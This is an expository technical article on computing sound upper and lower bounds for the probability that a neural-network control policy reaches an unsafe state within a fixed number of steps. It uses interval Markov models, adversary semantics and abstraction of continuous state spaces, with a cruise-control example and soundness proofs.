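# Computing bounds on the probability that a learned policy reaches an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps

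## The problem and the models it needs

Probabilistic safety verification calculates how likely a controller is to bring the system it controls into a dangerous state. The controller is usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which the network acts repeatedly in a simulated environment and the training program adjusts it to collect more reward. A controller that earns a high reward can still cause accidents. Test runs catch some of them, but they cover only the starting points somebody tried, and they can easily miss a failure that happens once in ten thousand runs. Verification aims to establish a bound that holds for every starting point in a given range, for instance that the chance of a crash within 7 time steps is at most 4 per cent.

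The methods come from control theory, operations research and formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines. The exact probabilities in these problems usually cannot be computed, so the analyst computes ranges that are certain to contain them.

### A cruise controller

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a small driving problem with two cars. The lead car travels at a constant 28 metres per second. The following car starts 3 to 10 metres behind it, at a speed between 26 and 32 metres per second. At every time step, a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units chooses whether the following car accelerates or decelerates at 1 metre per second squared. A run fails if the following car gets ahead of the lead car's position, which on a real road means a collision. They asked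 how likely a failure is within 7 steps. They used such a short horizon because calculations for longer ones generally did not finish within the three-hour limit.

The *state* is the list of numbers that determines what can happen next. In the example, the gap and the following car's speed are enough because the lead car's speed never changes. An *action* is something the controller can do, in this case accelerate or brake. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Here the policy is the trained network, which gives probabilities, so in some state it might brake with probability 0.8 and accelerate with probability 0.2. The *closed loop* is the system together with the fixed policy that controls it. From a given state of the closed loop, only chance determines what happens next. The *unsafe set* contains the states that count as failures,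 and the *horizon*, written k, is the number of steps within which a failure counts.

In the cruise problem, only the policy is random, because the cars obey deterministic equations of motion. A drone in gusty wind moves randomly even if its policy always picks the same action in the same state. In both cases the closed loop is a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. P(s, s′) denotes the probability that the chain moves from state s to state s′ in one step. For the cruise controller, P(s, s′) is the sum of the policy's probabilities for all the actions that lead from s to s′.

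### The bounded reachability probability

The quantity to calculate is the *bounded reachability probability*: the probability that the closed loop, started in state s, enters the unsafe set at some step from 0 to k. Call it p(s, k). A run that enters the unsafe set at step 3 and has left it again by step 7 still counts as a failure. A backward recursion gives the value:

- p(s, k) = 1 if s is unsafe.
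- p(s, k) = 0 if s is safe and k = 0.
- p(s, k) = Σ P(s, s′) · p(s′, k − 1) in all other cases, with the sum running over the possible successors s′.

The last line is an average over the next state s′. With k steps to go, the system moves to some s′, and the same problem remains with k − 1 steps to go.

A chain with two states is enough to see it work. The state "driving" is safe and the state "crashed" is unsafe. From "driving", the chain moves to "crashed" with probability 0.1 and stays where it is with probability 0.9. With no steps left, p(driving, 0) = 0, while p(crashed, 0) = 1. With one step left,

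p(driving, 1) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1,

and with two steps left,

p(driving, 2) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

A direct calculation gives the same answer. The car stays safe for both steps with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so it reaches an unsafe state within two steps with probability 1 − 0.81 = 0.19.

For the cruise controller, the requirement is that p(s, 7) stay below a chosen threshold for every start state s. The figure of interest is therefore the largest p(s, 7) over all the starts. (Bacci and Parker's formula for it has an infimum, where the sense requires a supremum.)

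### Why a continuous state space needs cells

The cruise problem is easy from a single start state. With two actions and 7 steps, there are at most 2⁷ = 128 action sequences, and a computer can run the recursion over all of them at once. But the problem covers every start state with a gap between 3 and 10 metres, and there are infinitely many of these. Running the recursion at a thousand of them gives a correct answer for each but no guarantee about the points in between, where the network may behave quite differently.

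Randomness in the environment makes the probability harder to compute. If a gust of wind can push a drone by any amount within a range, the sum in the recursion becomes an integral, and it may be impossible to compute the probability exactly even for one start state. *Robust Dynamic Programming for Temporal Logic Control of Stochastic Systems* (2018) states that over uncountable state spaces the probability usually cannot be computed analytically, and some approximation is inevitable.

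The usual approximation cuts the state space into finitely many regions, called *cells*, and treats each cell as a single state. In the cruise problem, one cell might hold all states with a gap between 5 and 6 metres and a speed between 29 and 30 metres per second. The finite model over the cells is called the *abstraction*. Ideally it would behave exactly like the original system, but Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta (2015) note in *Formal Verification and Synthesis for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* that such an abstraction can be difficult or impossible to find, particularly when the original system is random.

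The abstraction uses intervals of transition probabilities because states in the same cell do not behave alike. *Abstraction Pathologies In Markov Decision Processes*, by Tagorti, Scherrer and colleagues, gives an example in which one state in a cell leads to a target cell with probability 0.9 and another leads there with probability 0.1. If the abstraction used the average, 0.5, the calculation would give neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value. Keeping the whole range [0.1, 0.9] avoids this problem. In general, the lower end of the interval is the smallest probability, over all states in the cell, of landing anywhere in the target cell, and the upper end is the largest. If these extremes are hard to compute exactly, a wider interval also works, provided it contains the probability for every state in the cell.

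Bacci and Parker observe that policies from deep reinforcement learning tend to give very different action probabilities in different states, so they label transitions with intervals instead of the single numbers they used in earlier work.

### Interval Markov models

An *interval Markov chain* is a Markov chain in which each transition has a lower and an upper probability instead of one value. For example, a cell might have three possible successors: the unsafe set, with interval [0.1, 0.3]; a cell where the cars are close, with [0.2, 0.5]; and a cell where they are far apart, with [0.4, 0.6]. A *feasible distribution* is a choice of one probability from each interval such that the probabilities sum to 1. The choice 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 is feasible, but the three upper ends are not, because they sum to 1.4. Since the sum is fixed, choosing one probability restricts the others. If the "close" cell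 has probability 0.5, the "far" cell needs at least 0.4, which leaves exactly 0.1 for the unsafe set.

Intervals can also contradict each other. *Reachability analysis of uncertain systems using bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (Wu and Koutsoukos, 2008) prevents this by requiring that, for each state and action, the lower bounds sum to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1. This suffices because if every probability rises gradually from its lower bound to its upper bound, the total starts at or below 1 and ends at or above it, so at some point it equals 1. In the example the sums are 0.7 and 1.4, so the condition holds.

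The set of all feasible distributions at a state is the *ambiguity set*, the term used in *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li and Shapiro, 2023). Other authors call it the "uncertainty set". *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) explains that "ambiguity" follows a convention from decision analysis, in which "uncertainty" refers to random quantities with known probabilities and "ambiguity" to unknown probabilities.

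Calculating with an ambiguity set requires selecting a distribution from it. An imagined chooser called the *adversary* picks a feasible distribution at each step to make the result as bad or as good as possible. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) call this chooser "nature" in their survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, and Bacci and Parker call it the "environment policy". The adversary's choice at one step does not limit its later choices. Iyengar adopts the name "rectangularity" for this independence, shows that the backward recursion depends on it, and warns that it is not always an appropriate assumption. For safety bounds, the assumption errs on the side of caution, because giving the adversary more freedom can only push the upper bound up and the lower bound down.

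A Markov decision process (MDP) is a Markov chain in which a decision-maker picks an action at every step. An *interval MDP*, or IMDP, is an interval Markov chain with an additional choice in each state, where each choice has its own set of intervals. In controller design, the choices are the controller's possible actions. A closed loop has no such actions left, but Bacci and Parker still need an interval MDP because they split each cell into pieces on which the network's probabilities vary little, and each piece becomes one choice. The finite model does not record which piece the real system is in, so for an upper bound the calculation uses the piece with the highest failure probability.

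Definitions differ on whether the probability interval for a possible transition can start at zero. Bacci and Parker, like Suilen and colleagues, require each transition either to be impossible or to have an interval with a lower end above zero, which rules out an interval such as [0, 0.2]. Suilen and colleagues explain that many algorithms for unlimited horizons first analyse which states can reach which, and the result must be the same for every feasible distribution. A calculation over a fixed number of steps can skip that analysis, so it can use intervals that start at zero.

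### Soundness and the gap

A bound is *sound* if it is guaranteed to hold for the original system, even if it is loose. The term goes back at least to *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Givan, Leach and Dean, 1997), which calls a range of values sound if it contains the policy's value in every exact model that the intervals permit. Here we must also show that a bound computed for the finite model holds for the continuous system.

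Let U(c, k) be the upper bound for cell c with k steps left. A cell that contains any unsafe state gets the value 1. For the other cells, suppose that the bounds for k − 1 steps are already correct, and take any real state s in c. From s, the closed loop enters each cell c′ with some total probability P(s, c′). These totals lie inside the intervals and sum to 1, so they are themselves a feasible distribution. Hence

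p(s, k) ≤ Σ P(s, c′) · U(c′, k − 1) ≤ U(c, k).

The left inequality holds because no state in c′ has a failure probability above U(c′, k − 1), and the right one holds because the adversary picks the feasible distribution that makes the sum largest. Induction from k = 0 extends the argument to any horizon. Bacci and Parker prove the corresponding theorem for their interval MDP.

The *gap* is the upper bound minus the lower bound. Suppose that "driving" in the two-state chain is now a cell whose states crash in the next step with a probability anywhere in [0.05, 0.2]. An adversary that maximizes the crash probability picks 0.2 at both steps, so the upper bound over two steps is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. Minimizing it means picking 0.05 both times, which gives a lower bound of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975 and a gap of 0.2625. A system that actually crashes with probability 0.1 per step has a two-step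 crash probability of 0.19, which lies between the bounds.

A sound bound can be too loose to be useful. For example, it is sound to say of any system that the probability is between 0 and 1. Bacci and Parker's results for the cruise controller include two sound upper bounds that differ widely. With one configuration, an abstraction of 3,776 states took 29 minutes and gave a bound of 0.62. With another, 16,899 states took 152 minutes and gave 0.031. Someone who had seen only the first bound might have rejected the controller. Since Bacci and Parker report only upper bounds, the true worst-case probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.031.

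### Where the models came from

Several fields developed interval models independently and for different reasons. In formal methods, Jonsson and Larsen (1991) wanted to describe what a system may do before anyone has built it. In *Specification and refinement of probabilistic processes*, they labelled the transitions of their specifications with sets of allowed probabilities. In one of their interpretations, a specification stands for the set of all processes that satisfy it, so a stricter specification stands for a smaller set. In *Interval-Valued Finite Markov Chains*, Kozine and Utkin (2002) started from reliability data. They argued that expert judgements and patchy records cannot produce precise probabilities without drastic and often arbitrary assumptions, so they extended Markov chains to use intervals of probabilities.

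Givan and colleagues brought the idea to artificial intelligence. Their bounded-parameter MDP is an interval MDP that also has intervals on the rewards. They introduced it to represent both imprecise knowledge of the parameters and variation among states that a modeller has grouped together. The second use is the relevant one for cells. The journal version, *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000), presents the model as an efficiently solvable special case of a broader class with imprecise parameters. Givan and colleagues' convergence results relied on discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. The probability of reaching a state is not discounted, and Wu and Koutsoukos later proved convergence for that case with an unlimited horizon.

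Operations researchers had worked on the problem since at least 1973, when Satia and Lave studied decision processes with imprecise transition probabilities. The general theory came three decades later, from Iyengar, in a report published in a journal as Iyengar (2005), and from Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. Both worried that a policy computed from estimated probabilities can do badly when the estimates are slightly off, and both solved the problem with a backward recursion against an adversary. Nilim and El Ghaoui found that this takes almost no extra computation for well-chosen ambiguity sets. In his report, Iyengar concedes that Nilim and El Ghaoui had the computational results first, but complains that they missed the importance of rectangularity.

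Control theorists then applied the models to continuous systems. Lahijanian and colleagues gave a procedure for abstracting random systems in discrete time, and *Specification-guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems* (2019) gave one for a class of dynamics in which the states reachable from a cell are easy to enclose. New variants of the models are still appearing, such as the one Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti propose for nonlinear systems in *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*. Bacci and Parker handled policies that are neural networks with random choices, which the earlier work on continuous systems had not covered.

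### The procedure from start to finish

Lahijanian (2013), in *Formal verification and control of discrete-time stochastic systems*, divides the work into three steps: build a finite Markov model, translate the requirement onto it, and search for the best policy. When the policy is already trained, the search is unnecessary and the work is to improve the bounds.

1. Fix the question: the policy, the start states, the unsafe set, the horizon k, the acceptable probability, and the sense in which the answer is to be a worst case.
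2. Cut the state space into cells. For the upper bound, mark every cell that contains an unsafe state as unsafe.
3. For each cell, find a lower and an upper probability of moving to each other cell. The method depends on where the randomness comes from and on whether its distribution is known or has to be estimated from data. In Bacci and Parker's experiments, building the model took most of the running time.
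4. Compute the bounds by robust value iteration, which is the backward recursion with an adversary choosing a feasible distribution at every step.
5. Compare the bounds with the acceptable probability. An upper bound below it proves that the policy meets the requirement, and a lower bound above it for some start state proves that the policy does not. If the acceptable probability lies between the two, find out which cells and intervals cause the gap, narrow them, and solve the model again.
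6. Check the final number for rounding errors and programming mistakes, and compare it with simulated runs of the original system. A failure rate well above the upper bound, over many runs from one start state, points to an error in the model or the code.

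## Deciding which worst case to compute

At every step, an interval MDP leaves open which of the current state's choices applies and which feasible distribution governs the next move. An analyst can resolve each of these to maximize or minimize the failure probability, which gives four numbers for the same model. The result also depends on whether the adversary may pick a new distribution when the system returns to a state, and on whether its picks in different states are linked. A wrong decision on any of these can produce a bound that the real system violates.

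### The four extreme probabilities

For example, a cell might have two parts, A and B. States in A fail within the horizon with probability between 0.1 and 0.2, and states in B with probability between 0.5 and 0.6. The interval MDP has one choice for each part, and the adversary then picks a value from that part's interval.

| Choice | Adversary | Value | If the choice is the position in the cell | If the choice is the controller's action |
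|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | max | 0.6 | sound upper bound | worst action, worst probabilities |
| min | min | 0.1 | sound lower bound | best action, most favourable probabilities |
| max | min | 0.5 | no bound | worst action, most favourable probabilities |
| min | max | 0.2 | no bound | the failure probability a controller can promise not to exceed |

When the policy is fixed, the choice represents the system's unrecorded position in the cell. An upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state must therefore maximise over both positions and distributions (max-max), and a lower bound must minimise over both (min-min).

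Bacci and Parker define max-min and max-max as lower and upper bounds on the *maximum* probability in an interval MDP. The pair should not be used as an interval for the failure probability, because they warn that max-min is "not necessarily a lower bound" on it, though it may help to guide refinement. In the example, max-min is 0.5, but a state in part A may fail with probability 0.1.

Every state in B fails with probability at least 0.5, so 0.5 is a valid lower bound for the worst state in the cell if B contains a possible start state and the run begins there. If the system only reaches the cell at a later step, it may always arrive in A, and then the maximum over the choices describes a case that never occurs. Min-max gives 0.2, which is not a valid upper bound because states in B can fail with probability 0.6.

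In synthesis, where the task is to design a controller, the controller does make the choice. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, define the achievable probability of meeting a requirement as a maximum over the controller's policies of the minimum over the adversary's responses. For an event one wants to avoid, the controller minimizes and the adversary maximizes, so the formula becomes min-max. If A and B were two actions, the controller could pick A and guarantee a failure probability of at most 0.2. That guarantee would be wrong in verification, where A and B are two parts of a cell and the controller can't choose between them.

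The definition of when two states behave alike also depends on how one interprets the two open points, which is why *Probabilistic Bisimulations for PCTL Model Checking of Interval MDPs* (2014) gives two definitions.

### Marking cells for the lower bound

For the upper bound, a cell with any unsafe state counts as unsafe. Running min-min on the same labels can give a lower bound that is too high. Suppose a cell in the cruise problem covers gaps from −0.5 to 0.5 metres. The upper-bound labelling gives the whole cell the value 1, but a car 0.3 metres behind the one in front has not failed and may still brake in time.

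The lower bound needs the opposite rule, under which a cell counts as unsafe only if all of it is unsafe. Let L(c, k) be the lower bound for cell c with k steps left:

- L(c, k) = 1 if every state in c is unsafe.
- L(c, 0) = 0 for every other cell.
- L(c, k) = min Σ q(c′) · L(c′, k − 1) in all other cases, where the minimum runs over the choices in c and their feasible distributions q.

The proof is the one for the upper bound with the inequalities reversed. An unsafe state has failure probability 1, which no lower bound exceeds, and for a safe state s in c,

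p(s, k) ≥ Σ P(s, c′) · L(c′, k − 1) ≥ L(c, k).

The two bounds therefore need two labellings of the same cells and two runs of the solver. If a program stops exploring at every cell that contains an unsafe state, the mixed cells, which contain both safe and unsafe states, will have no outgoing transitions. Giving those cells the value 0 in the lower-bound run is sound but loose. If the unsafe set is so thin that no cell fits inside it, the lower bound is 0 everywhere, however dangerous the policy is.

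For a range of start states, the worst-case probability lies between the largest L and the largest U among the cells that contain start states. The smallest L is instead a lower bound on the failure probability from the most favourable start.

### A fixed or a changing adversary

A run may visit the same state several times. A *fixed adversary* picks one distribution for each state at the start and uses it at every visit, while a *changing adversary* can pick a different one each time.

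Papers use different names for the two versions. Sen, Viswanathan and Agha (2006), in *Model-Checking Markov Chains in the Presence of Uncertainties*, call an interval Markov chain with a fixed adversary an "uncertain Markov chain" and one with a changing adversary an "interval Markov decision process", although their model has no additional choice in each state. Bart, Delahaye and colleagues (2017), in *Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints*, use the terms "once-and-for-all" and "at-every-step" semantics, and Suilen and colleagues use static and dynamic uncertainty. Citations don't reliably identify the version either. Sen and colleagues credit Kozine and Utkin with the changing version, whereas Chen, Han and Kwiatkowska (2013), in *On the complexity of model checking interval-valued discrete time Markov chains*, cite the same work for the fixed one.

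A small example shows that the difference matters. From state s, the system stays in s with probability 0.5, goes to u with probability p, and goes to v with probability 0.5 − p, where p can be anything from 0 to 0.5. From u, it fails at the next step with probability 0.5 and otherwise stays safe forever. From v, it always fails after exactly two steps. The horizon is k = 3.

Write p for the value at the first step and p′ for the value at the second, in case the system is still in s. The system can fail in three ways:

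- It goes to v at once, with probability 0.5 − p, and has just enough time left to fail.
- It goes to u at once and fails there, with probability 0.5p.
- It stays in s for one step, then goes to u and fails there, with probability 0.5 × p′ × 0.5 = 0.25p′.

Going to v at the second step is harmless, because the horizon ends before the failure. The total is 0.5 − 0.5p + 0.25p′.

A fixed adversary has p = p′, so the total is 0.5 − 0.25p, which ranges over [0.375, 0.5]. A changing adversary has the range [0.25, 0.625], with the maximum at p = 0 and p′ = 0.5 and the minimum at p = 0.5 and p′ = 0. Changing helps the adversary because v is the more dangerous successor while there is time to fail there, and u is more dangerous afterwards.

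For cells, only the changing adversary is sound. Suppose that s is a cell containing two states, s₁ and s₂, whose transition probabilities are known exactly. From s₁, the system goes to v with probability 0.5 and to s₂ with probability 0.5. From s₂, it goes to u with probability 0.5 and to s₁ with probability 0.5. The abstraction treats the two states as one cell with p anywhere from 0 to 0.5. A run that starts in s₁ has p = 0 at the first step and p = 0.5 at the second, so it fails with probability 0.625. A run that starts in s₂ fails with probability 0.25. Both values lie outside the fixed adversary's range. The real system's transition probabilities never change, but p does, because the system can return to the cell in a different state. *Satisfiability Bounds for ω-regular Properties in Interval-valued Markov Chains* (Dutreix and Coogan, 2018), whose intended uses include discretised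 continuous systems, accordingly lets the adversary choose again at each step.

The fixed adversary suits a system that really has finitely many states and whose probabilities are constant but unknown, such as the failure rate of a component. The changing adversary still gives valid bounds for such a system, because it can choose the same probabilities at every step. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui estimate ranges for the probabilities on the assumption that they are constant, then solve the changing version to get an upper bound on the worst-case cost, since the fixed version "seems to be hard to solve". They show that, with a discounted cost, the difference between the two versions shrinks to zero as the horizon grows.

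Suilen and colleagues write that the distinction matters only in models with cycles and an infinite horizon. The example has a cycle but a horizon of only 3, so the distinction can also matter for step-limited probabilities. Their claim does hold for a finite horizon if the modeller gives every time step its own copy of the states. The system then visits each copy at most once, and a fixed adversary can choose a different p for each copy. Grand-Clément (2026) describes this as one of two set-ups for finite horizons in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction using Convex Optimization and Game Theory*.

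### What changes without a horizon, and how hard each version is

With no limit on the number of steps, the two adversaries give the same range. In the example, u leads to failure with probability 0.5 and v with probability 1, however long the system has stayed in s. The best choice of p is therefore the same at every visit to s, and both ranges are [0.5, 1]. With a finite horizon above 3, the ranges differ, but each further step halves the difference.

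Chen and colleagues prove that, without a step limit, fixed and changing adversaries give the same range of probabilities for every interval Markov chain. A changing adversary can do anything a fixed one can, so its range is at least as wide. In the other direction, standard MDP theory shows that an adversary with unlimited time can do just as well by using the same distribution at every visit to a state, which amounts to picking a single fixed chain. The second part of the argument fails under a step limit, because the best distribution then depends on the number of steps left. Bart and colleagues prove the same result and extend it to chains whose interval endpoints depend on parameters.

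Chen and colleagues also show how to compute these unlimited-horizon probabilities in polynomial time. The obstacle was that an ambiguity set can have many corners, each of which acts like a separate action in an ordinary MDP. In an example adapted from Bahmani and colleagues, a state with 11 successors, each with the interval [1/22, 3/22], has an ambiguity set with 2,772 corners. Chen and colleagues write a linear programme with one constraint per corner and solve it by the ellipsoid method, which doesn't require a full list of the constraints, only a quick test that finds a violated one if there is one.

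The two versions can give different answers for requirements that combine several probability statements. PCTL, a logic for such requirements, can express that a car has at least a 90 per cent chance of reaching a state from which the chance of a crash is below 1 per cent. Sen and colleagues showed that a computer can check PCTL requirements in either version with a polynomial amount of memory. For the fixed adversary, they treated every unknown transition probability as a variable, which leads to constraints containing products of variables. They proved this version of the problem both NP-hard and coNP-hard, so a polynomial-time method is unlikely. For the changing adversary, they showed only that the problem is at least as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time, and Chen and colleagues later found a polynomial-time method for it.

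Chen and colleagues gave further evidence that the fixed-adversary problem is hard. They showed that a solver for it could also decide whether a sum of square roots of given integers exceeds another given integer. When they wrote, whether that second problem is even in NP had been an open question since 1976.

Neither paper's version of PCTL can express a step limit, so these results do not establish the complexity of bounded reachability. The problem is still simple for a changing adversary, because robust value iteration needs only k passes over the model. For a fixed adversary, the failure probability is a polynomial of degree up to k in the unknown transition probabilities, and maximizing it can be hard.

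### Independence between states

Suilen and colleagues distinguish two degrees of rectangularity, the assumption that the adversary's choices do not restrict one another. An ambiguity set is *(s, a)-rectangular* if each state-action pair has its own separate set of distributions. It is *s-rectangular* if choices for different actions in the same state may restrict one another, but choices in different states may not. Interval MDPs are always (s, a)-rectangular.

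Because of this independence, once the values for k − 1 steps are known, the worst distribution in a state depends only on the values of its successors. The backward recursion can therefore solve one small problem per state and choice. That problem can include constraints on groups of successors of a single state, but constraints that link different states violate the independence. Suilen and colleagues list evaluating a given policy for discounted rewards with a fixed adversary as polynomial for convex rectangular sets and NP-hard for non-rectangular ones.

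In synthesis, even a link between two actions of the same state makes it matter whether the adversary sees the controller's action before it picks. Suilen and colleagues give an example with rewards of 50 and 100, in which making one action worse makes the other better. The adversary can hold the expected reward down to 55 if it sees the action, but only to 75 if it doesn't. The issue does not arise for max-max and min-min, where the controller and the adversary have the same objective.

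Treating states as independent loosens the bounds when one unknown constant drives several transitions. Suppose that q, the probability of a westerly gust at each step, is constant but known only to lie between 0.1 and 0.9. In state a, a westerly gust pushes a drone into state b, and without one the drone is permanently safe. In state b, the drone hits a wall unless another westerly gust carries it clear. It crashes with probability q(1 − q), which is between 0.09 and 0.25. An interval model gives both transitions the interval [0.1, 0.9] and lets q differ between the two states. Its adversary uses q = 0.9 in a and q = 0.1 in b, which yields an upper bound of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Swapping the two values yields a lower bound of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. No state occurs twice in a run, so the loss of precision comes entirely from treating the states as independent.

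The bound of 0.81 is loose only if q is constant. If the wind can shift between steps, so that q is 0.9 at the first step and 0.1 at the second, the drone crashes with probability 0.81.

*Parameter lifting* handles constant parameters by splitting their range. It drops the requirement that a parameter have the same value in every state and lets an adversary pick an extreme value in each state separately. *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (2026), which applies the technique to step-bounded reachability, notes that the resulting error shrinks as the extreme values move closer together. In the drone example, one can split [0.1, 0.9] into equal pieces, solve a separate interval model for each and keep the largest upper bound. Two pieces give a bound of 0.45, four give 0.35 and eight give 0.30, against a true maximum of 0.25. The number of pieces multiplies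 with each added parameter, so splitting three parameters into eight pieces each requires 512 models.

Another remedy is to remove the links before lifting. In *Generalized Parameter Lifting*, Heck, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) transform the chain so that fewer transitions depend on each other, and report that this speeds up verification, in some cases by orders of magnitude. In the drone example, merging the two moves gives a single transition from a to the crash with probability q(1 − q). Its interval is [0.09, 0.25], which is the exact range of q(1 − q).

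Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, use shared parameters when the intervals come from data. In their running example, a Mars rover receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. The probability of successful communication at a given position is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, with known coefficients v₁ and v₂ and unknown reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂. Data from one position therefore help estimate the probability at all the others. If data from elsewhere put θ₁ in [0.6, 0.8] and θ₂ in [0.2, 0.4], then at a position with both coefficients equal to 0.5 the probability must lie in [0.4, 0.6], even if the rover has never been there. The set of models that fit all the data is not rectangular, and finding the best policy against it is NP-hard in general. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore enclose it in simpler sets, which keeps the guarantees sound, and offer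 several enclosures that trade tightness against computing time. On their benchmarks, the estimates were substantially tighter than those from separate intervals.

Some partly linked sets still allow an efficient recursion. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, build all the transition probabilities from a common set of uncertain factors. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses shared factors for the transitions in one group of states and treats the remaining states as independent.

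No general method of this kind is known for transition probabilities that are linked in arbitrary ways. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls evaluating a given policy under linked transition probabilities an unresolved challenge. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026), which covers long-run average rewards, notes that the equation behind the recursion typically does not hold.

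How much this matters for a trained policy depends on where the intervals come from. If the dynamics are known and the intervals arise only because cells group different states, the intervals don't share an unknown constant, so it is natural to treat them as separate and let the adversary change its choice at each step. If the environment contains a constant that nobody has measured exactly, such as the friction of a road surface, it is worth splitting the constant's range and building one abstraction for each piece.

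## Building the model when the policy itself is random

When the environment is deterministic, every transition probability comes from the policy network, and the model needs intervals only because the network's output varies within a cell. Bacci and Parker therefore compute, for each cell and action, a region that contains every possible next state and an interval that contains every probability the network assigns to that action.

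### Cells and successor regions

Their cells are *template polyhedra*. A template is a fixed list of directions in the state space, and a cell consists of all states s that satisfy

δ · s ≤ c(δ) for every direction δ in the template.

All cells share the same directions and differ only in the limits c(δ). If the state is the pair (gap, speed), the directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) give rectangles. Adding the four diagonals (±1, ±1) gives octagons, which can also limit the sum and difference of gap and speed. A template may also include any other slopes.

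Let E(s, a) be the state that follows s under action a. The successor region of a cell under a is a template polyhedron that contains E(s, a) for every s in the cell. We find the smallest such polyhedron by maximizing δ · E(s, a) over the cell for each direction δ and using the maximum as the new limit c(δ). If E is linear, each maximization is a small linear programme.

Suppose that each step of the cruise problem lasts one second and that a cell covers gaps from 5 to 6 metres and speeds from 29 to 30 metres per second. If the following car accelerates, its new speed is the old speed plus 1, and the new gap is the old gap plus 28 minus the old speed. The smallest rectangle around the successors has gaps from 3 to 5 and speeds from 30 to 31. The new gap and the new speed add up to the old gap plus 29, which lies between 34 and 35. The rectangle includes the point (3, 30), where the sum is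 only 33, so no state in the cell leads there. An octagon can also limit the sum, and here it encloses the successors exactly, with half the rectangle's area. The successor region becomes a cell at the next step, so any extra states in it get successors of their own, some of which may be crashes.

Directions can also follow the shape of the policy. Bacci (2021), in *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, sampled a car-following network and chose slopes that match the boundary between the regions where it mostly accelerates and mostly brakes. To cover one part of the state space with cells on which the action probabilities vary little, he needed 450 rectangles, 334 octagons or 25 octagons with adjusted slopes. Adjusting the slopes helped much less in a full seven-step analysis of the cruise problem, where it reduced the model from 16,899 states with ordinary octagons to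 14,626.

A pendulum's dynamics are nonlinear, so linear programmes do not apply directly. Bacci split each region into small intervals and approximated the dynamics linearly in each interval. This is sound only if the successor region is large enough to allow for the approximation error.

### From action probabilities to transition intervals

Let π(s, a) be the probability with which the network picks action a in state s, and let c₁, c₂ and so on be the pieces into which Bacci and Parker divide a cell c, one for each choice of the interval MDP. For piece cⱼ and action a, they need two numbers such that

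π_L(cⱼ, a) ≤ π(s, a) ≤ π_U(cⱼ, a) for every state s in cⱼ.

Let R(cⱼ, a) be the successor region of piece cⱼ under action a. Under choice j, the lower probability of moving from c to a region c′ is the sum of π_L(cⱼ, a) over all actions a with R(cⱼ, a) = c′. The upper probability is the same sum with π_U in place of π_L, capped at 1. Most of these sums have a single term, because different actions usually lead to different regions.

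The model grows outward from the start states:

1. Cover the start states with cells.
2. Mark every cell that contains an unsafe state as unsafe, and do not continue from it.
3. Divide each remaining cell into pieces wherever the network's probabilities vary too much across it.
4. For each piece and action, compute the successor region and the probability interval.
5. Treat the successor regions as new cells and repeat from step 2, until the model is k steps deep.

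The cells of such a model do not form a grid and may overlap. Even without splitting, the 128 action sequences of the cruise problem lead from one start cell to 128 regions at the seventh step, and every split adds more.

To slow this growth, Bacci and Parker can check whether a new region lies entirely inside a cell that the model already contains, and if so, send the transition to that cell instead. This is sound because an upper bound for the larger cell holds for every state in it, and the model continues from that cell for at least as many steps as the new region needs. But merging can make the bound much looser. In a bouncing-ball problem with rectangular cells, it reduced the model from 23,337 states to 7,796 but raised the upper bound from 0.006 to 0.63. Bacci attributes this to a few large cells that absorbed most of the others, so when one of them touched the unsafe set, the bound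 rose for everything merged into it.

### The soundness theorem

As before, U(c, k) is the upper bound for cell c with k steps left, here the max-max value of the interval MDP. Bacci and Parker's theorem states that

p(s, k) ≤ U(c, k) for every state s in c.

The soundness proof for a grid adds up the probabilities of entering separate cells. Here the cells can overlap, and a next state may lie in several of them, so the proof uses the probabilities of the actions instead.

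The theorem holds for every unsafe s, because U(c, k) is then 1, and for every safe s with k = 0, because p(s, 0) is then 0.

Now suppose that the theorem holds for k − 1 steps, and let s be a safe state in c. If c has the unsafe mark, U(c, k) is 1 and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise s lies in some piece cⱼ. For every action a, the next state E(s, a) lies in R(cⱼ, a), so by assumption

p(E(s, a), k − 1) ≤ U(R(cⱼ, a), k − 1).

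Give each region c′ the probability q(c′), defined as the sum of the true values π(s, a) over the actions with R(cⱼ, a) = c′. Each q(c′) lies in its interval, because every π(s, a) lies between its own two bounds. The values q(c′) sum to 1, because the network's action probabilities do. So q is a feasible distribution for choice j, and

p(s, k) = Σ π(s, a) · p(E(s, a), k − 1) ≤ Σ q(c′) · U(c′, k − 1) ≤ U(c, k).

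The first sum runs over actions and the second over regions. The last inequality holds because U(c, k) is the maximum over all choices and feasible distributions, including choice j with q. By induction, the theorem holds for every k.

In their proof, Bacci and Parker assign every transition its upper probability simultaneously. These values generally sum to more than 1, so they are not a feasible distribution. The theorem is still correct, as the argument with the true probabilities shows.

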